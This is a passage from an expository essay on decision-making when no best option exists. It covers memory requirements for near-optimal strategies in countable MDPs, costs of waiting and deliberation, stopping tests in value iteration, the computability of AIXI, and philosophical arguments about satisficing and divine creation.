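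If the goal is to reach a target at least once, the agent needs no memory. Donald Ornstein proved in 1969 that for every positive tolerance, some strategy without memory or randomness is epsilon-optimal from every starting state (reported in Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2022, *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*). If we treat the payoff as a chance of success, as with Bertram's prisoner, the bounded curve becomes a problem of this kind, and "press from step 7 on" is a suitable strategy for a tolerance of 0.01.

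Ornstein's theorem is more limited than it may seem. In the button problem, the situation includes the step number, so the agent doesn't have to remember it. A memoryless strategy may also prescribe actions for infinitely many situations with no simple pattern, which a small agent might be unable to store. And the theorem guarantees only that a good memoryless strategy exists. Other memoryless strategies, such as "always wait", can be bad.

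An agent needs memory when it has to avoid a disaster forever. In another example from the 2024 paper by Kiefer and colleagues, the agent chooses a level of care i at every step, and disaster follows with probability 2^(−(i+1)). Every level carries some risk, so an agent that always uses the same level, or switches between a fixed number of levels, is certain to meet disaster eventually. But an agent that starts at level 7 and raises the level by one at every step has a total risk of at most 1/128. To do this forever, it needs a counter with no upper limit.

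An agent can also miss its goal by becoming cautious too quickly. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that have to visit a target infinitely often. In one example, option i leads to the target with probability 2^(−i) and to permanent failure with probability 3^(−i), and otherwise the agent tries again. If the agent uses the same option every time, it eventually fails. If it moves to the next option after each attempt, its chance of reaching the target falls so quickly that it eventually stops reaching it.

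The solution is to use option 1 twice, option 2 four times, option 3 eight times, and so on. The agent then makes one visit per round on average, while the risk of failure in round i is at most (2/3)^i. These risks have a finite sum, so the agent has a positive chance of succeeding forever. If it starts with option 15, the total risk is below 0.01.

A step counter is enough in this example, and T. P. Hill asked in 1979 whether it always is. Kiefer and colleagues showed that it isn't. In their counterexample, the agent goes through endless stages and can take risks in each one to reach a target. A strategy that depends only on the situation and the step number succeeds with probability 0. The agent takes either too many risks or too few, because it can't tell whether it has already reached a target in the current stage. One extra bit records this. The agent takes the risks while the bit is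 0, then sets it to 1 after reaching a target and plays safe until the next stage. Kiefer and colleagues proved that a step counter and one bit are always enough for an epsilon-optimal strategy of this kind.

Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2020), in *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, extended this result to a large family of goals called parity objectives. Each situation has a number from a finite list, and the agent succeeds if the highest number that comes up infinitely often is even. A step counter and one bit of memory are enough, however long the list is. In *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, Kiefer and colleagues had already shown that, for each of these goals, either the agent can do without memory in every such process, or there is some process in which no strategy with finite memory is enough.

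| Goal | Memory that is always enough for an epsilon-optimal plan | Memory that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target once | none | – |
| Avoid a disaster forever | a step counter | any fixed amount |
| Visit a target infinitely often | a step counter and one bit | any fixed amount, or a step counter alone |

A deadline reduces the memory an agent needs. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen consider processes with n situations in which an agent tries to reach a target within a given number of steps. An epsilon-optimal strategy then needs at most about log log(1/epsilon) + n + 1 bits, with logarithms to base 2. In one of their examples, the agent waits for an opportunity that comes with probability 1/2 at each step. It can then take a slow route that is certain to reach the target or a quick one that works half the time. The quick route is better only if the deadline is very close by then. If the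 deadline starts far away, the opportunity will almost certainly come well before it, so an agent that tolerates a loss of epsilon can always take the slow route. The agent therefore needs to count only about log(1/epsilon) steps, which is about 20 for a tolerance of one in a million.

The agent needs about the same amount of memory for the button on the bounded curve. With a tolerance of one in a billion, it presses the button at step 30, and five bits are enough to count to 30.

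In a game against an opponent with finitely many options in each situation, a player who wants to reach a target has an epsilon-optimal strategy that needs randomness but no memory. This is not always true if the opponent can have infinitely many options. Kiefer and colleagues (2022) construct a game in which the player can reach the target with probability 1 from every situation that the player controls. But if the player uses only an unbounded step counter, randomness and a finite amount of private memory, the opponent can make the chance of success as small as it likes.

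A player can also be certain to win without any limit on how long it takes. In a simpler game from the same paper, the opponent picks a number i, and the player reaches the target i steps later without having to do anything. The player always wins, but the opponent can make the wait longer than any limit set in advance.

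## Costs of thinking and waiting, and knowing when a plan is near-optimal

A charge for each step of waiting can make the agent press the button even if it has no tolerance, no aspiration level and unlimited computing power. Suppose the charge is 0.01 per step. On the bounded curve, waiting from step 5 to step 6 adds about 0.016 to the payoff, but waiting one more step adds only about 0.008. The agent should therefore press at step 6, where it gets 0.984 minus 0.06 in charges, or about 0.924. This is a true best plan, and the agent will keep to it if it replans at step 6, because it can't recover past charges and the charge for the next step still exceeds what that step adds.

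### A charge for every step

On the linear curve, with a charge of 0.01 per step, each step still adds 0.99, so pressing one step later is always better. A constant charge creates a best plan only if it is at least 1 per step, which leaves the agent no reason to wait. A rising charge can create a best plan that still involves waiting. If the charge is 0.01 for the first wait, 0.02 for the second, and so on, the charge for the hundredth wait equals the 1 it adds, so steps 99 and 100 are tied as the best times to press.

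A charge can also be too small on the bounded curve if it shrinks along with the improvements. If the charge for each wait is half of what the wait adds, the agent faces a bounded curve half as high.

The next table gives the best pressing time for several constant charges.

| Charge per step | 1 − 2^(−t), the bounded curve | 1 − 1/(t + 1) | 1 − 1/ln(t + e) | t, the linear curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
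| 0.01 | step 6 | step 9 | step 11 | none |
| 0.001 | step 9 | step 31 | step 57 | none |
| 0.000001 | step 19 | step 999 | about step 11,400 | none |

On the logarithmic curve, a tolerance and a charge lead to very different stopping times. With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent waits about 2.7 × 10^43 steps, because it stops only when little improvement is left. With a charge of 0.01, it presses at step 11, when the payoff is only about 0.62, because a charge makes it stop once improvement is slow, however much is left.

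### A risk of losing everything

A constant risk of destruction can also create a best plan. Suppose the button has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at every step and yields no payoff once broken. On the linear curve, a plan to press at step t has an expected value of t × 0.99^t, which peaks at about 36.6 at both steps 99 and 100. The calculation is the same as for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, but this agent is patient and is only less likely to receive a late payoff.

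As with discounting, the agent has a reason to stop only if the payoff eventually grows more slowly than the risk reduces it. If the payoff grows by 2 per cent per step and the risk of losing it is 1 per cent, each wait multiplies the expected payoff by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, so the agent should always wait. In triple-or-nothing, the risk is 50 per cent per toss, but the stake triples, so each toss multiplies the expected payoff by 1.5.

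*An optimal stopping paradox* describes the linear case as a company that grows by a fixed amount per unit of time and may shut down at any moment. The post argues that the owner faces the same problem at every moment, so an owner who waits at the start will wait forever. Selling at the time that looked best at the start would require sticking to a plan that no longer made sense.

This argument is wrong because the owner has more to lose as the company grows. With a 1 per cent risk per step, an owner at step 10 risks losing 10 to gain 1, which is a good bet. At step 100, the company is worth 100, but waiting one more step has an expected value of 101 × 0.99, or 99.99, so the owner should sell. The argument would be correct for a company that grew by a fixed percentage, because the gain and the possible loss would then grow together.

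However, the agent does need to know the risk. Suppose it is unsure how fast the button tends to break, and its beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.01 per step. The chance that the button survives until step t is then 100/(100 + t), so a plan to press at step t on the linear curve is worth 100t/(100 + t). This rises towards 100 without reaching it, so again there is no best plan. The agent lowers its estimate of the risk the longer the button survives, so it waits at every step until the button breaks.

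### Charging only for thought

In these examples, the charge or the risk ends the deferral. The agent's limits have no effect, since a perfect maximizer would press at the same step. A charge on thinking alone need not make a limited agent stop, though people often expect it to.

Suppose each comparison between pressing and waiting lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, while waiting itself doesn't lower it. The agent could make the comparison once and then wait out of habit, losing only 0.01 and never pressing the button. A penalty on thinking can therefore set a deadline if the agent presses when it stops thinking, but not if it keeps waiting by reflex.

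The theory of choosing computations assumes that an agent acts when it stops thinking. In 1968, J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing calculations by how much they are expected to improve a decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later turned this idea into a sequential decision problem and used it to control a program that played Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs that computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. The agent should stop thinking when no computation has a positive value.

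Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, proved a limit on how long such an agent thinks. Their agent has to choose one of several actions whose values are uncertain. It can run simulations to learn more, each at a cost c, and its payoff is the value of the chosen action minus c for every simulation. On average, the best way of deliberating uses at most

(value of perfect information) / c

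simulations, where the value of perfect information is how much the agent would gain on average from learning the truth before choosing. The reason is simple. Simulations can't improve the choice by more than perfect information would, and an agent that expected to spend more than this improvement would do better to choose at once.

One example compares two actions. The first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. The agent can simulate the second action, and only the number of successes minus the number of failures matters. Knowing the true success rate would be worth 1/12.

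| Cost of one simulation | Best lead at which to stop | Average number of simulations | Limit from the value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 8.3 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.6 | 16.7 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 14.1 | 83.3 |

The limit applies only to the average. At a cost of 0.005, successes and failures may keep cancelling out, so the agent might need any number of simulations before either leads by two. Hay and colleagues' theorem implies that an optimal agent has zero probability of computing forever, although they write in their introduction that it can. A positive probability would make its expected cost infinite.

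Some problems also have a firm cap on the number of simulations worth running. If one action has a known chance of success and the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an optimal agent never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each one. If c is 0.001, the cap is 247.

A cruder rule is to run another simulation only if that single simulation would be worth its cost. Looking one step ahead makes an agent wait forever at the button, but here it makes the agent stop too early. In the example with two actions, the agent would stop after one simulation, however small the cost of another. A second simulation could at most bring the lead back to zero, where the two actions look equally good, so it could never make switching to the other action strictly better. The agent would continue only if it considered the value of a longer series of simulations. Hay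 and colleagues prove that whenever an agent following the cruder rule would run another simulation, an agent following the best rule would too.

Both limits require a positive cost for each computation, and the general one also requires the value of perfect information to be finite. A patient maximizer doesn't count delay as a cost, so any cost must come from something else, such as electricity or the risk that the opportunity disappears. If computation is free (c = 0), dividing by c gives no limit. The possible gains on the linear curve are also unlimited.

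### Deciding how long to decide

Finding the best way to deliberate is itself a decision problem, often a much harder one than the original. If taking longer to solve it reduces the agent's payoff, the agent should also consider how long to spend on it, and so on.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The person could just pick an amount, or first choose a method for picking one, or first choose a way of selecting that method, and so on. Each added choice seems to correct an omission in the previous description of the problem, so it is unclear which problem the person really faces.

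The economist Barton Lipman answered in 1991 by including all the levels at once. He showed that the growing descriptions converge to a limit that contains every ordinary action and every way of deliberating. A rational agent should choose the best option in this limit, and its lower-level decisions are rational if they follow from that option. For instance, if the best option is to take the first satisfactory hotel room, then booking that room is rational.

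Even if the regress ends in this way, the agent faces an enormous problem. Thorstad doubts that people with limited time and knowledge face anything like it, since each further level is much harder to think about and soon adds very little. The problem may also have no solution. He cites a model by Philippe Mongin (2000) in which the only solutions were procedures that always choose the same action, whatever the world is like. Such procedures are usually irrational because they ignore evidence.

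Adding more levels of deliberation can't create a best plan for the button. If waiting and thinking are free, any way of deliberating ends in one of the plans the agent already had, and none of those is best. Lipman's limit then has no best option either.

The utility lost by thinking at each level limits how many levels are worthwhile. If each level lowers the agent's utility by at least 0.01 and a better decision can raise it by at most 1, thinking through more than a hundred levels is never worthwhile. But the agent still wouldn't know which of the hundred to use, and working that out would also lower its utility. In practice, it has to start from some rule or habit that it hasn't deliberated about.

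Thorstad also objects to deriving the rationality of an action from the rationality of the deliberation behind it. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would waste much effort, so a sensible policy for when to check will allow some mistakes. Someone may have been right not to check, even though the quick reasoning was unreliable and the answer was wrong. Thorstad thinks we lose these distinctions if we give the policy, the reasoning and the answer a single verdict.

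### Why a calculation can stop too early

An agent with a tolerance also has to know when it is within epsilon of the supremum. The first-entry rule, for instance, relies on the promised value, which the agent may first have to calculate. The highest payoff the agent has found so far is only a lower bound on the supremum. An agent that has examined the bounded curve up to step 20 knows that it can get about 0.999999, but it needs a further reason to believe that no later payoff is much higher.

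This difficulty arises in value iteration, a standard way of calculating the best attainable value. A planning program starts with a low estimate for every situation. In each round, it replaces each estimate with the best expected value one step ahead, using the previous round's estimates. If the aim is to reach a target, the estimate after n rounds is the best chance of reaching it within n steps. Programs commonly stop when no estimate changes by more than some small amount in a round.

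With discounting, this test can be made safe. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the last round changed no estimate by more than 0.001, the next round can change each estimate by at most 0.0009, the one after that by at most 0.00081, and so on. All later changes to an estimate total at most 0.009. Without discounting, the changes need not shrink this way, and many small ones can add up to a large error.

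Haddad and Monmege give an example in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (2016) that amounts to a simple game. A player starts in the middle of a line, ten places from a winning end and ten from a losing end. A fair coin decides the direction of the first move. After that, each toss either moves the player one place further in the same direction or sends them back to the middle. Since the two ends are equally easy to reach, the chance of winning is 1/2.

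| When the calculation stops | Rounds | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate changes by more than 0.001 | 10 | 0.000977 |
| No estimate changes by more than 0.1 per cent of its value | 780 | 0.198 |
| The upper and lower estimates differ by at most 0.001 | 10,548 | between 0.4995 and 0.5005 |

Haddad and Monmege obtained the first two results with PRISM, a widely used program for analysing probabilistic systems. Both times, it indicated that the calculation had converged and gave no warning. After ten rounds, the estimate includes only the 1/1,024 chance of winning in ten straight moves. Later rounds add the small chances of winning after returning to the middle and trying again, which together bring the total up to 1/2.

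Their solution adds a second set of estimates that start too high and come down. In this game, the lower estimate is the chance of having won by round n, and the upper estimate is the chance of not yet having lost. The gap between them is the chance that the game is still undecided. When the gap is at most epsilon, both estimates are guaranteed to be within epsilon of the true value. They also prove that the number of rounds can be bounded in advance, and the bound for this game is about 71,000.

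### Upper limits and endless waiting

The upper estimates can get stuck if the agent can wait forever. Suppose an agent can either take a gamble that succeeds half the time or wait and face the same choice again. Its best chance of success is 1/2, but an upper estimate that starts at 1 stays there, because waiting leads back to the same choice, where the upper estimate is still 1. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that the upper estimate is often a useless 1 for this reason.

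The program makes much the same mistake as an agent that counts promised value it will never collect. Haddad and Monmege correct it by finding groups of situations in which an agent could circulate forever, merging each group into a single situation, and removing the actions that keep the agent inside it. The agent in the example then has to take the gamble, and the upper estimate falls to 1/2. Merging doesn't help at the button, where every wait leads to a new step with a higher payoff, so there is no group to merge. The upper limit of 1 on the bounded curve is also correct, even though no plan attains it.

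A sound stopping test took surprisingly long to find. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that programs stopped without a guarantee until two groups independently discovered, only a few years before the paper, how to use upper limits to decide when to stop.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that the usual test had met the requested precision in most case studies. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues checked 294 standard calculations with a requested precision of one in a million. The usual test stopped too early in 67 of them, though no error exceeded 0.01. But in a realistic model of an error handler outside this collection, the usual test gave a probability of about 0.33 when the correct value was about 0.69. The two-sided method generally took only modestly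 longer, so there is little reason to rely on the usual test when an error would matter.

Upper limits do not remove rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, as Baier and colleagues acknowledge. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) presents a version of the two-sided method with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Games in which two players move at the same time are harder. For these, *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) explains that lower estimates alone give only a worst-case guarantee, which requires a number of rounds that grows doubly exponentially with the number of situations. The paper therefore adds upper limits.

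### When no program can tell

These methods work for an agent that knows its situation and has a complete, finite model of the world. If the agent sees only imperfect signals of its situation, its best action may depend on everything it has seen. With a fixed number of steps, it could in principle check every plan, but without a limit there are infinitely many. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that planning in partly observed problems with no limit on steps is undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. Leike and Hutter (2017) cite this result in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* as background to their work on more general environments.

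Leike and Hutter ask how hard it is to compute the choices of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. They assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the discount weights of all future steps add up to a finite number. An agent can then ignore the distant future and lose little value. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, everything after the next 51 steps carries less than half a percent of the total weight.

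Under these assumptions, a program can compute an epsilon-optimal plan for any known, computable environment. It looks far enough ahead to estimate the value of each action and takes the one that seems best. Since small losses at successive steps add up, the estimates must be more precise than the tolerance for the whole plan. Exact optimality is harder because when two actions have equal values, the program may be unable to confirm it, since the values could still differ in a digit it hasn't calculated. A tolerance removes this difficulty by making either action acceptable when the values are very close.

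A tolerance is less helpful to AIXI, which doesn't know its environment. Leike and Hutter show that some program can approximate an epsilon-optimal version of AIXI in the limit, meaning that it keeps producing provisional choices and its choice is near-optimal after a long enough run. But nobody knows in general how long that takes, so an agent using such a program could already have an epsilon-optimal choice without being able to tell.

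They also prove that no program can always do better than this. For a suitable version of AIXI's initial beliefs, the agent at some point has to choose between two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain computer program halts, and otherwise leads to an environment that soon ends. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, even after allowing for the agent's other hypotheses, so an agent with a tolerance of 1/9 has to choose the better one. Doing this for every such program would require a general test for halting, which Turing proved impossible.

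A fixed lifetime doesn't remove this obstacle. An earlier version, *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), also considers agents that weigh all rewards equally up to a known final step. Near-optimal planning is computable for these agents if they know the environment, but can still be uncomputable if they use AIXI's beliefs.

A patient maximizer with no final step falls outside both sets of assumptions, and it may be unable to find a near-optimal plan even when it knows the environment. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 0.5 until a given Turing machine halts and 1 from then on, and the agent has a tolerance of 0.1. The agent should wait for the 1 if the machine will eventually halt, however long that takes, and otherwise press at some point and collect 0.5. A program that produced an epsilon-optimal plan for every machine would in effect have to determine whether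 each one halts, which no program can do, even though the environment is completely known and easy to simulate.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the same problem is trivial. A payoff of 1 at step 5 is worth only about 0.59 at the start, so pressing at once for 0.5 is within 0.1 of the best attainable value unless the machine halts within four steps, which the agent can check by running it for that long.

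In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's discounted rewards with a utility that the agent assigns to its whole history. They prove that a best policy exists if this utility is continuous, which means roughly that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. The button violates this condition. An agent that presses at step 1,000 has the same history until then as one that never presses, but on the bounded curve the first gets almost 1 and the second gets 0. Wyeth and Hutter note that there is often no best policy when an agent cares about events that no finite part of its history can settle.

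## Is the stopping point arbitrary?

Suppose an agent presses at step 7 because its tolerance is 0.01, and someone asks why it didn't wait for step 8. Waiting carried no penalty and would have added about 0.004. The agent can cite its tolerance, but with a tolerance of 0.005 it would have pressed at step 8 and collected more. Agents with an aspiration level face the same challenge, since a slightly higher level would usually have yielded more.

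### Choosing the tolerance

Suppose the agent chooses a tolerance in advance and presses at the first step whose value is within that tolerance of the supremum. On the bounded curve, halving the tolerance makes the agent press exactly one step later.

| Tolerance | The agent presses at | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | step 4 | 0.9375 |
| 0.01 | step 7 | 0.9922 |
| 0.001 | step 10 | 0.9990 |
| 0.0001 | step 14 | 0.9999 |
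| 0 | never | 0 |

Choosing a tolerance is therefore the button problem again. Every positive tolerance is worse than half of it, and zero is worst of all.

Using a second tolerance to choose the first doesn't help. If the agent accepts any tolerance that leads to a payoff within 0.01 of the supremum, then 0.01 qualifies, but so does every smaller positive number, and the agent may still press at any step from 7 on. Like the regress of deliberation, this one ends only if the agent accepts some starting point without justifying it.

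On the bounded curve, however, the choice makes little difference. An agent with a tolerance of one in a billion presses at step 30 and gets less than 0.008 more than an agent that presses at step 7. Both do far better than one that never presses. On the linear curve, an arbitrary choice can make a very large difference, since an agent with a level of a million gets 999,000 more than an agent with a level of 1,000.

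### The unit of value

Decision theorists usually treat a utility scale like a temperature scale, whose zero and unit are conventions. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change which lotteries the agent prefers. A sensible stopping rule should therefore give the same result on every such scale, but some of the rules discussed so far don't.

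| Utilities on the bounded curve | Within 0.01 of the supremum | At least 99 per cent of the supremum | Within 1 per cent of the range from never pressing to the supremum |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | step 7 | step 7 | step 7 |
| all multiplied by 100 | step 14 | step 7 | step 7 |
| all divided by 100 | step 0 | step 7 | step 7 |
| all raised by 100 | step 7 | step 0 | step 7 |

The last rule compares the shortfall from pressing now with the range, which is the difference between the supremum and the value of never pressing. Multiplying the utilities by a positive constant changes both amounts by the same factor, and adding a constant changes neither, so the agent presses at step 7 on every scale. The rule also works for an agent that re-plans, because the range, unlike the shortfall, stays the same while the agent waits.

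The figure of 1 per cent is still arbitrary, and so is the lower end of the range. In Satan's Apple, with Meacham's values, taking every piece is worth −9 to Eve and the supremum is 1. One per cent of that range is 0.1, so she can stop after four pieces. If expulsion were worth −100 instead of −10, taking every piece would be worth −99, and 1 per cent of the range would be 1, so she could stop without taking any apple. A harsher punishment for never stopping lets her stop with less, even though it doesn't change what she gets if she stops. Measuring from the value of taking no apple would avoid this and let her stop after seven pieces in both cases.

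The linear curve has no such range, because its supremum is infinite. The agent can still set a level that doesn't depend on the unit by making it a multiple of a reference gain. If the reference is the gain from pressing at step 1 instead of never pressing, a level of 1,000 times that gain is reached at step 1,000, whatever the unit. But if the reference is the gain from pressing at step 10, the same multiple is reached at step 10,000.

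An agent that switched from the linear curve to one with a supremum, just to get a stopping time, would be changing what it wants. The linear curve, the curve 1 − 1/(t + 1) and the bounded curve all rank the pressing times in the same order, but they represent different preferences about risk. On the linear curve, pressing at step 10 is exactly as good as a coin toss between steps 0 and 20. On the curve 1 − 1/(t + 1), pressing at step 10 is worth about 0.91 and the coin toss only about 0.48. The stopping time would also depend on which curve the agent switched to, since the 1 per cent rule leads to step 99 on the curve 1 − 1/(t + 1) and to step 7 on the bounded curve.

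### Tolerances from measurement error

An agent's limited precision might seem to provide a non-arbitrary tolerance. If it can measure payoffs only to within 0.01, it could treat payoffs closer than that as equal. In a footnote in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, the philosopher Michael Slote (1985) makes a related suggestion about wishes. He doubts that someone who is unsure how much extra money would benefit them can wish for a specific sum as the best one. To that extent, he thinks, such a person has to settle for an amount that is good enough.

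At the button, however, the agent knows from the description of the problem that the next step pays more, without measuring anything. An error that affects every payoff equally cancels out when the agent compares two steps. If the errors are random and average zero, pressing later still has the higher expected payoff. An agent that maximizes expected value would keep waiting in both cases.

An agent that ignores differences below 0.01 still has to decide which payoffs to compare. On the curve 1 − 1/(t + 1), waiting one more step adds less than 0.01 from step 9 on, so an agent that compares neighbouring steps presses there and gets 0.9. An agent that compares each payoff with the supremum presses at step 99 and gets 0.99. The waits between those two steps add 0.09 in total, although each adds less than 0.01.

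The agent might also be able to measure more precisely. If this takes no extra resources, the agent again faces an endless series of better options. If it does, the agent may have a reason to stop, as it does when there is a charge for waiting.

### Whether every choice is irrational

Some philosophers conclude that the agent can't choose rationally at all. Roy Sorensen writes of the owner of Pollock's EverBetter Wine that "reason declares there is no permissible alternative" (*Originless Sin*, 2006, quoted in Kraay's *Can God Satisfice?*, 2013). On this view, the owner is in a rational dilemma, where every available choice is irrational.

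The case for this view starts from a principle that is hard to deny in ordinary choices. If someone can have either $100 or $101 with no conditions, knowingly taking the $100 for no reason seems irrational. Pressing at any step violates the same principle, since the agent knows it could have had more for free. The next option is no less valuable just because the list of better options never ends.

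Bruce Langtry, whom Kraay also quotes, imagines that a powerful being offers to prolong your life by any finite number of good days. He argues that, on a correct theory, you should select a number that is good enough, so the theory shouldn't also rule out every number. A defender of rational dilemmas can reply that a theory doesn't have to provide a rational option in every situation. But if every choice is irrational, the agent needs some other standard to see that pressing at step 20 is much better than never pressing. Sorensen's view can allow that some irrational choices are worse than others, but then the agent has to use that ranking to decide.

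Slote rejects the principle itself. Kraay describes an example from Slote's book *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) in which a fountain gives off rays that bring life and happiness. People benefit more the closer they stand, but no position is the closest possible. Slote argues that standing at some distances is rational, though less than ideally rational. He compares this with supererogation in ethics, doing more good than morality requires. If a person can likewise do better than rationality requires, a choice can be rational without being the best available. Assuming from the start that forgoing something better is irrational rules out that possibility.

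It isn't always clear who accepts the dilemma. Kraay counts Schmidtz on Sorensen's side, because Schmidtz says a choice is rational only if the agent doesn't recognize clearly better reasons for an alternative. Chris Tucker's *How to think about satisficing* places Schmidtz among those who think one may choose an arbitrary high value. Tucker's reading fits Schmidtz's discussion of the wine better, since Schmidtz says the owner can justify picking some date, though not picking that date over the next.

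### Better and worse without a best

When the value of a life grows without limit as the life gets longer, Arntzenius and colleagues only rank the requests and set aside the question of which one is rational. The only further guideline they see depends on an arbitrary threshold.

An advantage of this view is that it adds nothing to what the payoffs already imply. It doesn't make step 7 special, and it still ranks never pressing below pressing at any step after step 0. But the agent has to choose an option, and the ranking doesn't determine which one. If the agent always moves to a higher-ranked option, it never presses. The ranking also doesn't imply that pressing at step 1 on the linear curve is unacceptable, only that infinitely many other choices are better.

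Those who say that any good enough choice is permissible draw a line somewhere in the ranking of options. Slote defends this view with examples. An office worker who isn't hungry turns down a free snack they know they would enjoy. A fairy-tale hero with one wish asks for enough money for his family to live comfortably, and declines when the wish-granter offers more. Both knowingly reject something better without seeming irrational. Slote presents this as a step beyond Simon, who wrote that a firm with several options at or above its aspiration level will choose the best one it knows of.

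One objection is that the hero may have hidden reasons, such as a fear of offending the wish-granter or of being corrupted by wealth. Slote agrees that some people would have such reasons but sees no need to assume that everyone does. He also distinguishes moderation from asceticism. An ascetic deliberately goes without, whereas a moderate person wants more up to a point and nothing beyond it.

Slote's examples give little support to a patient maximizer at the button. The moderate person's stopping point depends on what that person wants, so it isn't arbitrary. A patient maximizer always wants more, so its desires don't determine a stopping point.

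Another objection comes from *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (Bradley, 2006), which considers moral theories that permit any action with a good enough outcome. Bradley argues that every version he formulates lets people bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose that, on the linear curve, a machine will press the button at step 10,000 unless the agent presses first. An agent with a level of 1,000 would then be permitted to press at step 1,000, preventing a payoff ten times as large. We can avoid this result by permitting good enough choices only where no best option exists. With the machine in place, leaving the button alone is the best option.

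### Reasons for settling for less

Many critics of satisficing accept that a better option always gives the agent some reason to choose it, and that the agent may turn it down only if there is a countervailing consideration, such as a promise or someone's rights. Tucker accepts the first premise but thinks critics have assumed the second without defending it.

Tucker distinguishes two things a reason can do. It can justify a choice, making it acceptable unless something counts against it, or it can require the choice, making other choices unacceptable unless something counts in their favour. On his proposal, extra well-being does both until the agent is well off, and after that it only justifies. Someone who can have a life worth 9 million units of well-being or one worth 9 million and 1 may then choose either. Tucker claims to have shown only that the standard objections to satisficing don't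 refute this proposal, not that it is true.

This proposal is about agents that want only a good enough amount. For agents that want as much as possible, Tucker lists the lack of a best option among several commonly accepted countervailing considerations. A patient maximizer could cite this consideration, since it has no best option.

But this explains only why the agent may settle for less than the supremum, not why it should stop at step 7 instead of step 8. The lack of a best option justifies both equally. Tucker says later in the paper that a countervailing consideration must count against the better option, and that a reason doesn't do so if it also justifies choosing that option. By his own test, the lack of a best option doesn't seem to be a countervailing consideration against waiting one more step.

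### Picking without a reason

The agent might not need a reason to prefer step 7. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, which involves a reason to prefer one option, from picking, which doesn't. A shopper who takes one of several identical tins from a shelf is picking. Arntzenius and colleagues make a similar point about what would cause someone to ask for one lifespan instead of another. They compare the question to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. The ass goes to one of them instead of starving.

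Unlike identical bales, however, the steps at the button differ in value. The shopper loses nothing by taking one tin instead of another, but an agent that picks step 7 over step 8 loses 0.004. Picking is easier to defend on the bounded curve, where all late steps are nearly tied, than on the linear curve, where step 1,000,000 is worth far more than step 1,000.

Picking a step at random would still favour some steps, because in standard probability theory no lottery gives infinitely many steps the same chance. The chances must sum to one, but they sum to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is the same positive number.

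In a story by Arntzenius and colleagues, God is about to pick one of infinitely many planets, and the Archangel Gabriel thinks that every planet has the same infinitesimal chance. Satan numbers the planets and offers Gabriel a bet on each. Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet n and receives $1/2^n otherwise. Each bet looks favourable to Gabriel, but if he accepts them all, he receives less than $1 in total and pays $2 on the planet that God picks. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that a sure loss on infinitely many bets shows that Gabriel's beliefs are irrational.

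With ordinary probabilities, any lottery over the steps favours some of them. If a lottery is certain to make the agent press eventually, there is a step by which the agent is at least 99 per cent likely to have pressed. The agent still has to choose a lottery, and it would do better with one that makes it press later.

### A creator with no best world

Philosophers of religion have debated the same problem. Many of them believe that there is no best possible world, because every world could be better. Critics of theism, including William Rowe, have used this belief to argue that God doesn't exist. As Kraay sets out the argument, if a creator could have made a better world, then, other things being equal, the creator could have acted better, and a creator who could have acted better could have been better. So no creator could be unsurpassable, which God is supposed to be.

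In Kraay's account, Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder reply with a model in which God identifies the worlds that are good enough to create and then picks one at random. They accept that God could have made a better world but deny that God could have acted better. An agent at the button that follows this model might pick a random step from 7 onward.

Ordinary probabilities can't give every good enough world the same chance of being selected, because there are infinitely many of them. Whichever world is selected, the creator could also create a better one instead. The Howard-Snyders could answer that this improves the product but not the act. A patient maximizer can't give this answer, because it judges its acts by the expected value of their results. Whether the creator's method can be improved therefore depends on whether the quality of an act can be separated from the value of its results.

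Kraay complains that the Howard-Snyders assume, without showing, that an unsurpassable being could settle for a good enough world, which is what the argument denies. He makes the same complaint about Timothy O'Connor, who suggests that God creates a collection of infinitely many good universes. O'Connor accepts that no such collection is best, since for every infinite size there is a larger one, but he thinks that any of them is good enough.

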